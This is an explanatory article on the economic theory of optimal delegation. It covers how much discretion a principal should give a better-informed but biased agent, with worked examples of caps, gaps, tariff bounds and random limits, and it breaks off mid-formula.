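# Optimal delegation: how much discretion to give a better-informed agent

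## What a delegation problem is

Delegation theory is the part of economics concerned with how much freedom a person in charge should give someone who is better informed than she is but has somewhat different aims. She can limit in advance which decisions he may take without asking her, but she cannot reward or fine him according to what he decides. Economists have used the theory to study managers inside firms, regulated monopolies and the rules of legislatures. Most of it builds on Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis.

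*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm taking an established line of business into a new market. Headquarters has authority over investment, but a local manager sees how the market is doing and so knows better how much to spend there. He also likes running a large business, since building one may bring him higher pay and better promotions. If headquarters lets him choose the amount, he will adjust it to the market but spend too much. If headquarters sets the amount itself, it avoids his bias but makes no use of his knowledge.

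The *principal*, here headquarters, has authority over the decision and sets the limits. The *agent*, here the manager, is better informed and chooses within those limits. (By convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he".) The *state* is the fact that determines the right action, here the condition of the market, which only the agent sees. *Bias* is the gap between the action the agent prefers and the one the principal would prefer in the same state. A manager can be biased without being dishonest, for example if he sincerely thinks growth is good for the firm but overrates it by a constant amount.

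The *permitted set* contains the actions the agent may choose without asking. It might be an unbroken range, such as any sum up to $4 million, with $4 million as the *cap*, or it might be a short list of approved sums. If it contains only one sum, the agent has no discretion. *Transfers* are payments that depend on the agent's report or action, and the basic model rules them out. *Commitment* is the principal's ability to keep to the permitted set even when doing so becomes inconvenient.

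### The standard model

Much of the literature works with a simple version of the problem, which Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, call the uniform–quadratic–constant setting. The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The principal wants the action *a* to equal θ. The agent wants it to equal θ + *b*, where the bias *b* is positive and the same in every state. Each party's payoff falls with the square of the distance from the action that party prefers:

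$$v(a,\theta) = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad u(a,\theta) = -(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The first expression is the principal's payoff and the second is the agent's. The principal's *loss* is her payoff with the sign reversed, which is the squared distance between the action taken and the one she would have wanted. Because the distance is squared, the loss grows faster than the size of the miss. A miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and a miss of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Overspending and underspending by the same amount give the same loss, though a real headquarters might consider one worse than the other.

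If the right investment can be anywhere from $0 to $10 million, a bias of 0.25 means that the manager always wants to spend $2.5 million more than headquarters would if it knew what he knows.

Under full discretion the agent chooses θ + *b*. In a market that warrants $2 million he spends $4.5 million, and in one that warrants $9 million he spends $11.5 million. He overspends by *b* in every state, so the average loss is *b*².

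At the other extreme the principal fixes one action and ignores the agent. Her loss in state θ is (*a* − θ)², and its average over all states is

$$\int_0^1 (a-\theta)^2\,d\theta = \left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

She makes the first term zero by choosing *a* = 1/2. The remaining 1/12 is the variance of the state, which is her loss from ignoring everything the agent knows.

At *b* = 0.25, the average loss is 0.0625 with full discretion and about 0.0833 with the best fixed action. In money, the typical miss (the square root of the average loss) is $2.5 million with discretion and about $2.9 million without. Discretion does better on average, but a fixed $5 million is closer to the right investment than the manager's choice whenever the right investment lies between $2.5 million and $7.5 million, which is half the time. The fixed sum does worse on average because it misses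 by up to $5 million when the right investment is near zero or $10 million.

With squared losses and a constant bias, the expected loss is *b*² under full discretion and the variance of the state under the best fixed action, whatever the state's distribution. Full discretion is therefore better exactly when the bias is smaller than the state's standard deviation, which is about 0.289 for the uniform distribution. A firm can give full discretion to a rather biased manager in a volatile market, but when the market hardly moves, even a small bias can make it better to fix the sum in advance.

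That the manager fails this test does not mean he should have no discretion. In the single-decision case, as *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes, delegation loses all its value only when the bias reaches 1/2, at which point the best permitted set shrinks to a single action. For biases between 0.289 and 0.5, then, unlimited discretion is worse than none, and some limited amount is better than both. Finding the best limit means searching over all permitted sets *D*, a problem that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) puts in one line. For the payoffs above it reads

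$$\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-(a_D(\theta)-\theta)^2\big], \qquad a_D(\theta) \in \arg\max_{a\in D}\, -(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The right-hand part describes the agent, who sees the state and picks the option in *D* closest to θ + *b*. The left-hand part describes the principal, who foresees this and chooses *D* to minimize her average loss. In the standard model, the optimal choice is a cap, which the next section derives.

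The analysis so far assumes that the principal knows how likely each state is, which she may not in a new market. He and colleagues drop that assumption and have her minimise her loss in the worst state instead of her average loss. Full discretion still gives a loss of *b*², but the loss from the best fixed action is now 1/4, because it can miss by as much as 1/2. When *b* = 0.4, the fixed action has the smaller average loss (0.083 against 0.16), but full discretion has the smaller worst-case loss (0.16 against 0.25). He and colleagues prove that if the principal must announce a single permitted set without randomising, she can do no better than whichever of these two extremes has the smaller worst-case loss.

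### Why the principal does not simply pay

If transfers were available, the standard model would have an easy solution. Let headquarters charge the manager an amount *t* for every unit he invests, in the same units as his payoff. He then maximises

$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - t\,a,$$

and his best choice is *a* = θ + *b* − *t*/2. Set *t* = 2*b* and he chooses θ, exactly what headquarters wants, in every state. Headquarters can hand back the average charge as fixed salary, so the manager need not even be poorer for it. The whole difficulty of delegation therefore rests on the assumption that nobody can impose such a charge.

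In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström recalls his first job, as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had built a very large mathematical model to guide investment, and he visited the factories to collect data for it. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers to give him so that their own plans would be funded. He came to distrust the data, partly for technical reasons and partly because of this gaming, and advised dropping the project. His alternative, which he calls a failure, was to have factories pay for the funds they borrowed, at a price set at least partly by a market-like process.

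Holmström's later explanation is that strong financial incentives inside a firm reward what the firm can measure, and people neglect or fake the rest. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers daily on how many products they sold, and some of them opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmström cites figures showing that the accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. A charge on investment would encourage milder evasions, such as leasing what a manager would otherwise have bought. Holmström concludes that firms are often right to pay people a fixed wage and control them by rules about what they may do. He sees many bureaucratic restrictions as substitutes for incentive pay that would do more harm than good.

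Outside firms, the obstacle to transfers is often legal or political. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) describes regulation, politics and relationships inside firms as settings where an uninformed decision maker commonly cannot use transfers. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) adds the examples of a public regulator who can only accept or reject what a private company proposes, and an investor whose financial adviser earns the same whether or not the advice pays off.

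Ruling out transfers is still a simplification, because managers get bonuses and promotions, and officials can advance in their careers. The assumption fits best where those rewards depend only weakly on the particular decision.

### Permitted sets and rules about reports

Instead of giving the manager a permitted set, headquarters could ask him to report the state and then apply a formula to his report. No such formula does better than a well-chosen permitted set if the formula is deterministic, meaning that a given report always leads to the same action.

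Suppose headquarters announces that it will invest exactly what the manager says the market warrants. He sees a state of 0.4 but wants to invest 0.65, so he reports 0.65 and headquarters invests that amount. Although headquarters appears only to consult him, the rule has the same effect as giving him full discretion to choose any sum from 0 to 1.

Any deterministic rule leads to the same outcome as a set of permitted actions, namely all the actions that some report would produce. The agent knows the rule, so he finds the action in this set that he likes best in the true state and sends the report that leads to it. He would choose the same action if the principal had given him the set directly. Conversely, given a permitted set, the principal can announce that for each reported state she will take the action in the set that an agent in that state would choose. Every report then yields an action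 from the set, and the truthful report yields the agent's favourite, so he has no reason to lie. This is why Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, can replace the design of decision rules with the choice of a set of decisions.

Letting a report trigger a lottery, instead of a fixed decision, can sometimes help the principal, because the agent may dislike the risk that comes with exaggerating. Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), in *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, construct an example in which random rules bring the principal arbitrarily close to the payoff she would get if fully informed. They also prove that the best rule is deterministic when payoffs are quadratic and the distribution of states and the agent's bias meet a regularity condition, as they do in the standard model.

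The equivalence depends heavily on commitment. A manager with full discretion who picks 0.65 reveals that the state is 0.4, and headquarters would then like to cut the sum to 0.4. If he expects that, he will not pick 0.65, and his choice stops being a reliable guide to the market. The principal may also be tempted to loosen a limit. Under the best cap, as *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* points out, there are high states in which principal and agent would both prefer to exceed it. But if she allowed the higher actions, the agent would take them too often, so she does better by holding to the cap even when she can tell that it hurts her. It is doubtful that an organisation can do this when the boss keeps the right to decide, which Aghion and Tirole call formal authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A later section discusses authority without commitment.

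### Holmström's question

Holmström's question, as *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) restates it, is how much discretion to grant a decision maker who is better informed but potentially biased. He completed his thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, at Stanford in 1977 and published his statement of the problem in a 1984 chapter, "On the Theory of Delegation". Versions circulated in between, so later papers cite the same work under 1977, 1978, 1980 or 1984.

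He also gave a partial answer. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, he found conditions under which a single interval is the best permitted set, and showed that discretion should widen as the agent's preferences come closer to the principal's. Accounts differ slightly on how general the first result was. Ball and Gao say that he proved intervals optimal in the uniform–quadratic–constant setting, while *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) says that he considered only intervals from the start. Either way, he left open when a permitted set with gaps might do better, and much of the later theory is about that question.

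### What different kinds of evidence can show

A model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether any actual firm meets them. At Ahlstrom, Holmström would compare a small model's solution with what the factory was already doing, and treat a mismatch as a sign that he had left something out. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the state and the bias, so she can check directly whether people grant as much discretion as the theory recommends and whether agents use it as predicted, but the stakes are usually small and the task artificial. Field studies follow officials or employees doing real work under wider or narrower limits, but the researcher seldom observes the state or the bias and has to infer them from results. An office that grants more discretion may also differ from its neighbours in other ways. An institutional record, such as the history of a government's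 debt limit, covers a long enough period to show whether a government keeps to a limit once it becomes inconvenient, which is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Such records are few, however, and governments adopt limits for reasons that also affect their finances.

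## When the best limit is a cap or a range

### Deriving the cap

Suppose headquarters lets the manager spend any amount up to a cap *c*. In the standard model he wants θ + *b*, so he takes his preferred amount while it is below the cap and spends exactly *c* otherwise. The cap starts to bind at the state *t* = *c* − *b*. In lower states headquarters loses *b*², as it would under full discretion, and in higher states it loses (*c* − θ)². Its average loss is

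$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

The derivative with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*.

A shorter argument gives the same answer and also works for other distributions. Whenever the cap binds, the manager spends the same sum whatever the market is like, so headquarters is in effect choosing one fixed sum for all those states. The best fixed sum is the average of what it would want in them. The binding state therefore solves

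$$t + b = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \theta \ge t].$$

In the uniform model the average of the states above *t* is (1 + *t*)/2, which gives *t* = 1 − 2*b* and again a cap of 1 − *b*.

For the manager who always wants to spend $2.5 million too much, the best cap is $7.5 million, which he reaches once the market warrants spending $5 million. In weaker markets he overspends by $2.5 million, as before. In stronger markets he spends $7.5 million, which is the right amount on average, though it is too much when the market warrants $6 million and too little when it warrants $9 million.

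The loss is *b*² in a share 1 − 2*b* of the states. In the remaining share, 2*b*, it is the variance of a uniform variable over a stretch of that width, (2*b*)²/12 = *b*²/3. Adding the two parts gives

$$(1-2b)\,b^2 + 2b\cdot\frac{b^2}{3} = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

At *b* = 0.25 this is 0.0417, compared with 0.0625 under full discretion and 0.0833 with the best fixed sum. The typical miss falls to about $2 million. All of the improvement over full discretion comes from the strong markets, where headquarters doesn't use the manager's knowledge but loses only a third as much as it would by letting him choose.

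A floor would not help here, because the manager already spends too much in weak markets and a minimum could only raise his spending further. By the same reasoning, if he were biased towards spending too little, the best limit would be a floor without a cap.

### Why a larger bias earns less discretion

The formulas give these values for the uniform model.

| Bias | Best cap | Agent chooses freely in states below | Loss with best cap | Loss with full discretion |
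|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

Each extra $1 million of bias lowers the best cap by $1 million but shrinks the range of markets in which the manager gets his preferred sum by $2 million. A more biased manager reaches any given cap in weaker markets, where headquarters wants less spending. This lowers the average of what headquarters wants across the capped states, so the best cap falls too, which brings still weaker markets under the cap. At *b* = 0.5, the cap applies in every state. Ball and Gao note that, well beyond the uniform case, the best cap falls if the bias rises in every state.

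The table also shows that a cap helps little when the bias is small. It removes a fraction 4*b*/3 of the loss under full discretion, which is a third at *b* = 0.25 but only 13% at *b* = 0.1.

A cap that is too low can easily be worse than no cap. Setting *L*(*c*) equal to *b*² shows that this happens when *c* is below 1 − 2*b*. With a bias of $1 million, the best cap is $9 million, and a cap of $7.9 million is worse than none. An error of about the same size in the other direction does much less harm, since a cap of $10 million keeps half the gain. In this model, headquarters should err on the high side if it is unsure where to set the cap.

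### Bias that changes with the state

The derivation also works when the bias *b*(θ) varies with the state. The cap then starts to bind at the state *t* that solves *t* + *b*(*t*) = E[θ | θ ≥ *t*], so its position depends on the bias only at *t*. But when the bias varies, a range may no longer be the best kind of permitted set.

Melumad and Shibano (1991) studied this problem with a uniform state, squared losses and a bias that changes linearly with the state. A range remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) puts the threshold, in its formulation, at the point where the principal's preferred action moves twice as fast as the agent's as the state changes.

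Suppose a timid manager agrees with headquarters when the market warrants $5 million but otherwise moves only a third as far from that figure as he should. In a market that warrants $8 million he wants to spend $6 million, and in one that warrants $2 million he wants to spend $4 million. With full discretion, his typical miss is about $1.9 million. If headquarters permits only $2.5 million or $7.5 million, he picks the larger sum exactly when the market warrants more than $5 million. His typical miss drops to about $1.4 million because he can no longer stay close to $5 million. If he moved half as far as he should, the two arrangements would do equally well, and if he reacted more strongly than that, full discretion would do better.

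### When no other permitted set does better

The best cap is 1 − *b*, but headquarters could also permit a list of sums, or a range with a gap in it. Whatever set it permits, the manager's spending always follows his preferred amount, stays at one sum, or jumps to a higher permitted sum as the market improves. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, call the resulting patterns "escalators and stairs". A range is best when neither cutting a gap in it nor adding isolated sums outside it would help headquarters.

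Consider a gap first. Suppose headquarters forbids a narrow band of sums, of width ε, within the range where the manager now chooses freely. If he wanted a sum in the lower half of the band, he drops to its bottom edge, closer to what headquarters wants. If he wanted one in the upper half, he moves up to the top edge and overspends more. When the two cases are equally likely, average spending stays the same and it merely tracks the market less closely. The gap can pay only if the lower case is much more common. Let *f* be the density of the state, which measures how common each value is, and *f*′ its slope. For a narrow gap, the average loss changes by approximately

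$$\frac{\varepsilon^3}{12}\,\big[f(\theta) + b f'(\theta)\big].$$

The gap therefore does harm whenever

$$\frac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} > -\frac{1}{b},$$

which is the density condition that Ball and Gao state for a constant bias. It allows the density to rise as steeply as it likes and limits only how fast it may fall. Over a stretch of states as long as the bias, the density must fall by less than a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

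With a bias of $1 million, the condition holds if markets become half as common with each additional $1 million. A cap is then best, and because strong markets are rare, it is about $8.1 million, compared with $9 million in the uniform case. The condition fails if nine-tenths of markets are spread evenly between $0 and $5 million and the remaining tenth evenly between $5 million and $10 million, because the density drops ninefold at $5 million. The best single range still has a cap of $9 million, but also forbidding sums between $4.4 million and $7.6 million cuts the average loss by about 14%. Many managers who would have overspent slightly spend $4.4 million instead, and only a few jump to $7.6 million. The next section covers such gaps.

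Adding an isolated sum above the cap can leave headquarters worse off. In the original example, the cap is $7.5 million and the manager's bias is $2.5 million. If headquarters also permits $9.5 million, the manager is indifferent between the two sums when he wants their midpoint, $8.5 million, which happens when the market warrants $6 million. In all stronger markets he takes the larger sum. Those markets warrant $8 million on average, which is closer to $7.5 million than to $9.5 million, so headquarters does better with the cap alone. In general, no such addition helps if, in every state above the one where the cap starts to bind, the agent's preferred action is at least as high as the average action the principal would want in that state and all higher ones. The mirror image of this condition applies to a floor.

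Alonso and Matouschek carried the analysis to general state distributions and to biases that vary with the state in any continuous way. Their treatment of gaps uses a quantity that economists call the effective backward bias. For a constant bias it is

$$T(\theta) = F(\theta)\,\big(\theta + b - \mathbb{E}[s \mid s \le \theta]\big),$$

where *F*(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. It takes the action the agent prefers in state θ, subtracts the average action the principal would want over that state and all lower ones, and weights the difference by how likely those states are. A range requires *T* to be convex, meaning that its slope never falls, throughout the states in which the agent chooses freely. The second derivative of *T* is *f* + *bf*′, the same expression as in the gap calculation.

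According to Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, convexity and the tests at the two ends are jointly necessary and sufficient when losses are quadratic. Alonso and Matouschek add that the conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. This is because −1/*b* becomes a very large negative number as *b* shrinks, so only an extremely steep drop in the density could violate the density condition.

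### Other preferences, wasteful procedures and lotteries

Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, replace squared losses with much more general payoffs, which can treat overspending as worse than underspending. They also give the principal an additional tool, which economists call money burning. She may permit an exceptional action only if the agent first goes through some wasteful procedure, whose cost *m* reduces both parties' payoffs by the same amount. In notation close to the standard model's, the payoffs are

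$$w(\theta,a) - m \ \text{ for the principal}, \qquad \theta a + h(a) - m \ \text{ for the agent}.$$

The number κ measures how sharply the principal's payoff curves compared with the agent's. It is the smallest value that the ratio of their second derivatives in the action, *w*ₐₐ/*h*″, takes anywhere. Write *a*\*(θ) for the agent's preferred action and *w*ₐ for the principal's marginal gain from a higher action, which is negative where the agent already goes too far. The condition that rules out gaps is that

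$$\kappa F(\theta) - w_a(\theta, a^*(\theta))\,f(\theta)$$

must not fall anywhere in the range where the agent chooses freely. Further inequalities at the two ends rule out extra actions there. In the standard model (with both payoffs halved to fit this form) κ is 1 and *w*ₐ is −*b*, so the expression becomes *F* + *bf* and the density condition returns. A low κ makes the condition harder to meet. A gap makes actions more scattered, and a principal whose payoff curves only gently loses little from scatter.

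When the conditions hold with money burning allowed, the principal gains nothing by granting exceptions in return for paperwork. The paperwork would screen out some requests, but she shares the burden whenever the agent completes it. Amador and Bagwell find that allowing money burning leaves the conditions unchanged if the principal's payoff is no more curved than the agent's, and makes them stricter if it is more curved. Their conditions are sufficient in general and also necessary for a family of payoffs that includes the quadratic ones.

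Lotteries, much like wasteful procedures, discourage exaggeration by imposing a loss that the principal shares. Under squared losses, if a report leads to a random action with variance σ², both parties lose σ² more than they would if they got the average action for certain. Kovac and Mylovanov rule lotteries out under a regularity condition that Ball and Gao describe as a slightly weaker form of the density condition above, since it applies only where the agent's preferred action lies inside the range. A steep drop in the density among states where the cap already binds therefore does not matter.

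A cap can also be optimal when the agent chooses more than a single number. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) study an organisation that buys through a division. The division knows how valuable the purchase is but cares too little about the budget. Because only the supplier knows his own costs, the division offers him a menu of prices and quantities. Under additional assumptions about those costs, the organisation can do no better than to set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division offer any menu within those limits.

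### The link with persuasion

A principal can influence an agent by limiting his information instead of his actions. A school, for example, may tell employers a student's grade but not the exact mark. Economists call the choice of what to reveal the persuasion problem. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that every delegation problem of the kind discussed here has the same solution as a persuasion problem in which states and actions swap roles. A range of permitted actions corresponds to a range of states that the principal reveals exactly, and a gap between permitted actions corresponds to states that she lumps together.

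Their proof uses a third problem, in which an agent has to decide whether to act and may first pick one test from a menu. Each test shows whether the state is above or below some cutoff. Picking a cutoff from the menu is like picking an action from a permitted set, so the menu can represent a delegation rule. The same cutoffs also divide the states into groups, and the agent makes the same choice whether he learns which group the state is in or sees only the result of his chosen test. The menu can therefore represent a disclosure rule too.

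The equivalence requires changing the payoffs. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and an unbiased agent wants to match it. If the principal tells him only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses 2/3 when it is and 1/6 when it isn't. If he instead knows the state but she permits only 1/6 and 2/3, he switches at their midpoint, 5/12. So when the state is between 1/3 and 5/12, he chooses 2/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

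Economists gain a second set of tools, which Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk apply to a regulator who wants to maximise the total benefit to consumers and a monopolist but cannot observe the monopolist's cost. With linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the best rule is a price cap. If the regulator can force the firm to operate at a loss, the best cap equals the average marginal cost of the firms that price at the cap. This is the headquarters rule again, because the regulator would like price to equal marginal cost. If the firm can shut down instead, the best cap is higher, because a shutdown eliminates the whole benefit of the market.

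Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025) extend the equivalence to rules that use lotteries in the published version of *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, provided that higher states lead to higher actions in a suitable sense. They don't need this condition for payoffs of the linear type, which include squared losses.

### Tariff caps

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally agree on caps, called "bound" rates, rather than exact tariffs. Each government may apply any tariff up to its bound rate. Amador and Bagwell treat this as a delegation problem. Two governments negotiate before either knows how hard its domestic producers will press for protection. The importing government later observes that pressure and sets the tariff. It is the agent, and the principal's objective is the two governments' joint welfare at the time of the negotiation. The importing government is biased toward higher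 tariffs because a tariff lowers the price foreign exporters receive, and it ignores their loss.

In their linear example, the state is the weight that the importing government puts on its producers' profits. A weight of 1 means no special favour, and a tariff of 1/6 per unit (about 0.167) stops all trade. If every weight between 1 and 1.6 is equally likely, their formulas give the following tariffs.

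| Weight on producers | Tariff the importer prefers | Tariff that maximises joint welfare | Tariff applied under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1.3 | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| 1.6 | 0.141 | 0.129 | 0.094 |

The best cap is about 0.094, and the importing government's preferred tariff reaches it at a weight of 1.3. In half of all cases, the government applies a tariff below the cap because it prefers a lower one. Trade economists call the difference between the cap, or bound rate, and the applied rate binding overhang. In this model, a well-chosen cap ordinarily produces overhang. Lowering every cap to the applied rate to remove it would leave governments too little room to raise tariffs when pressure rises.

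The bias in this example shrinks as pressure grows, and at a weight of 1.75 stopping trade is both the importing government's choice and the joint optimum. If the highest possible weight approaches 1.75, the best agreement approaches full discretion, and the governments can do no better than having no agreement.

In this example, κ is 2/3. Amador and Bagwell show that a cap is the best possible agreement if κ is at least 1/2, the density of political pressure never falls, and the best cap binds in some states but not all. In the linear case, they also allow the density to fall at a moderate rate. Under these conditions, money burning does not improve on the cap, and neither do transfers between governments if enough of the money is lost. If little were lost, governments could use transfers to do better than a cap.

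*Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the same theory to the tariff-negotiating authority that the United States delegated under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 and later laws. It too gives conditions under which the best limit is a cap that binds in some states of the world.

Binding overhang is common in practice. Amador and Bagwell quote the WTO, which calls it "a prominent feature" of most members' commitments. They cite an estimate by Bouet and Laborde that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the bound rates. They also cite Beshkar, Bond and Rho, who predict higher caps and more frequent overhang for smaller countries and find support for this in the data.

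This evidence fits the theory, but it cannot show that negotiators chose their caps well, because a cap that is too generous also produces overhang. Horn, Maggi and Staiger also get overhang, but from the cost of writing detailed agreements. Amador and Bagwell (2012), in *Tariff Revenue and Tariff Caps*, derive caps from a model where governments differ in how much they need the revenue, which may describe some developing countries better than pressure from producers does. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of the pressure each government faced when it set its tariff, which outsiders cannot observe in the theory.

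## When gaps, defaults and random limits do better

A single range works well when the manager already knows the market and headquarters knows both his bias and how often each kind of market occurs. Even then, a gap can do better if strong markets are much rarer than weak ones. The case for gaps and other irregular limits is stronger when the manager or headquarters lacks any of this knowledge.

### When the agent has to work to become informed

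Finding out how much money a market warrants takes work, and a manager who can choose a safe, middling sum has less reason to do it. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, shows that a principal can gain by forbidding the safe choice, even when the agent agrees with her about the right action in every state.

His introductory example has a low, a middle and a high state, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and one action suited to each. Each party loses nothing if the action is right, 4 if it is one step off, and 16 if it is two steps off. The agent can learn the state, but doing so reduces the agent's own payoff by *c*.

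| Permitted actions | Average loss if uninformed | Average loss if informed | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the two extremes | 7 | 1 | 6 |

An uninformed agent normally picks the middle action. If that action is banned, he has to guess which extreme to choose, which hurts him badly. An informed agent is hurt by the ban only in the middle state, which occurs a quarter of the time. The ban therefore doubles what he gains from learning the state.

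If *c* is between 3 and 6, the ban makes the agent learn the state, and the principal's loss falls from 3 to 1. The agent is worse off because his loss is now 1 + *c* instead of 3, and the principal gains enough to compensate him only if *c* is below 4. If *c* is below 3, the agent would have learned the state anyway, so the ban only adds 1 to each party's loss. If *c* is above 6, he stays ignorant and both lose 7. So the ban helps the principal only if the agent cares enough about the decision to learn the state under the ban, but not enough to learn it otherwise. Szalay finds the same pattern in his general model.

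Szalay applies the idea to criminal courts, where a judge must convict or acquit even if the evidence is inconclusive. The example fits, but there are other reasons for having only two verdicts, such as the presumption of innocence. Szalay stresses that the ban works only if the principal cannot easily reconsider, because both parties would like to lift it once the agent has learned that the middle action is right. Courts meet this condition because a legislature can't change the law for each trial. A company may not, since its head office can change a spending rule in an afternoon.

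Ball and Gao add bias to this problem. Their agent, the manager, chooses how much effort to put into an experiment, and his effort determines the probability *e* that he learns the state. If the experiment fails, he learns nothing and acts as if the market were average, so in the standard model he wants to spend 1/2 + *b*. Ball and Gao point out that these failures put a lump of probability at one point, with a sharp drop just above it. When the agent is already informed, a sharp drop makes a gap worthwhile. Here, the size of the lump also depends on how hard he works.

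Ball and Gao prove that the best permitted set always excludes the sum that an uninformed manager would want. Usually it has a gap around that sum, and they call such a set hollow. For example, an uninformed manager with a bias of $0.5 million wants $5.5 million. Forbidding everything between $5 million and $6 million leaves him indifferent between those two amounts, and they assume that he then takes $5 million, which is what headquarters would choose with no information. The hollow set also has a higher cap than an informed manager would get, because more room at the top makes learning more attractive.

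In the standard model, a hollow set is best for every cost of information if the bias is at most 1/4. Up to that point the uninformed manager's favourite, 1/2 + *b*, lies below the ordinary cap of 1 − *b*. With a larger bias, permitting sums above that favourite starts to harm headquarters more than the manager's extra effort helps it. An ordinary range can then be best, with its cap set low enough to exclude his uninformed favourite. The third form, high-point, is a range plus one isolated sum that both parties consider too high in every state. The manager takes it only when he learns that the market is very strong, and the prospect of using it gives him another reason to find out. Ball and Gao construct a case where this form is best, but their numerical search with a more ordinary cost function found none.

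With that cost function, the probability of learning is 1 − exp(−*x*/κ), where *x* is the agent's gain from learning and κ measures how costly information is. For an unbiased manager and κ = 0.05, the best gap prohibits choices between about $3.8 million and $6.2 million. This wide gap raises the chance that the manager learns the state from 81% to 85%, but cuts headquarters' average loss by only about 4%.

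### Why a slightly biased agent can be better

When the manager is unbiased, a gap that leaves him worse off for knowing nothing hurts headquarters just as much. If the gap extends a distance *h* on either side of 1/2, he chooses 1/2 − *h* after a failed experiment, although both he and headquarters would have preferred 1/2.

Now replace him with a manager of bias *b* and raise every permitted sum by *b*. His incentive to learn is exactly what his predecessor's was. But if he learns nothing he chooses 1/2 + *b* − *h*, which is closer to what headquarters wants. With a uniform state, headquarters' average loss changes by

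$$b^2 - 2(1-e)\,h\,b.$$

When the bias is small, the second term is larger than the first, so the loss falls. In the example with κ = 0.05, headquarters would prefer any bias below about $350,000 to no bias, even without redesigning the gap.

Ball and Gao prove this for quadratic losses and symmetric state distributions, provided that information is easy enough to acquire. With their example cost function, this condition requires that an unbiased manager with full discretion would learn the state more than about 63% of the time. The best bias is never larger than about 0.045, or $450,000, whereas delegating to an informed manager remains worthwhile up to a bias of $5 million. Ball and Gao suggest that a politician may benefit from choosing a policy adviser whose politics differ from her own, but on these numbers the difference should be slight.

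### When effort changes the state

In both of these models, effort only reveals a state that is already fixed. In *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024), effort changes the state itself. The agent always observes the state and agrees with the principal about the right action, but he alone bears the burden of effort. The state is uniformly distributed over a range whose endpoints move with his effort, and the best set of permitted actions depends on how they move.

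| Effect of more effort on the possible states | Best permitted set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends rise | Floor | A manager who works harder wins more customers for a new branch, and his chief executive sets a minimum staff |
| Both ends fall | Cap | The mirror image of the branch |
| The range narrows | Floor and cap | A manager who screens candidates carefully gets a balanced team, and his chief executive bounds the share of staff in each job |
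| The range widens | Gap | An official can adapt an old project or attempt a riskier new one, and the mayor offers a large budget or none |

In each case, the principal forbids actions that suit the states that are likely when the agent makes little effort. The branch manager who doesn't look for customers ends up with many employees and little for them to do, which he dislikes as much as his chief executive does. The gap result in the last row holds only under extra conditions on the model.

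Gerardi and colleagues also find that a principal who wants more effort may have to grant more discretion, because the agent's effort changes which actions he is likely to need. Their model makes it harder to infer an agent's bias from the limits on his discretion. In the standard model, a minimum spend suggests that headquarters thinks the manager is too cautious, but in theirs headquarters may have set it only to get him to work.

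### When the principal has no probabilities

A headquarters guarding against the worst market can do no better with a fixed permitted set than with full discretion or none. Suppose the set lets the manager respond to the market at all. If it contains the exact sum he wants in some market, he overspends there by the full bias and the loss is *b*². If it contains no such sum, some choice he makes is even further from what headquarters wants.

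He and colleagues show that headquarters can improve on this by drawing the permitted set at random. At *b* = 1/2, full discretion and a fixed $5 million both have a worst-case loss of 1/4. Headquarters can lower that loss by permitting only $2.5 million with probability 1/3, and any sum from $5 million to $10 million with probability 2/3.

| Market warrants | Loss if only $2.5m is permitted | Loss if $5m–$10m is permitted | Average over the lottery |
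|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| $5 million | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| $10 million | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The fixed sum does well in weak markets and the range in the strongest ones. The lottery balances the two, which lowers the worst-case loss to 3/16 (0.1875).

The best random rule always permits a default action,

$$a_0 = b\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{\,1-1/b}\right),$$

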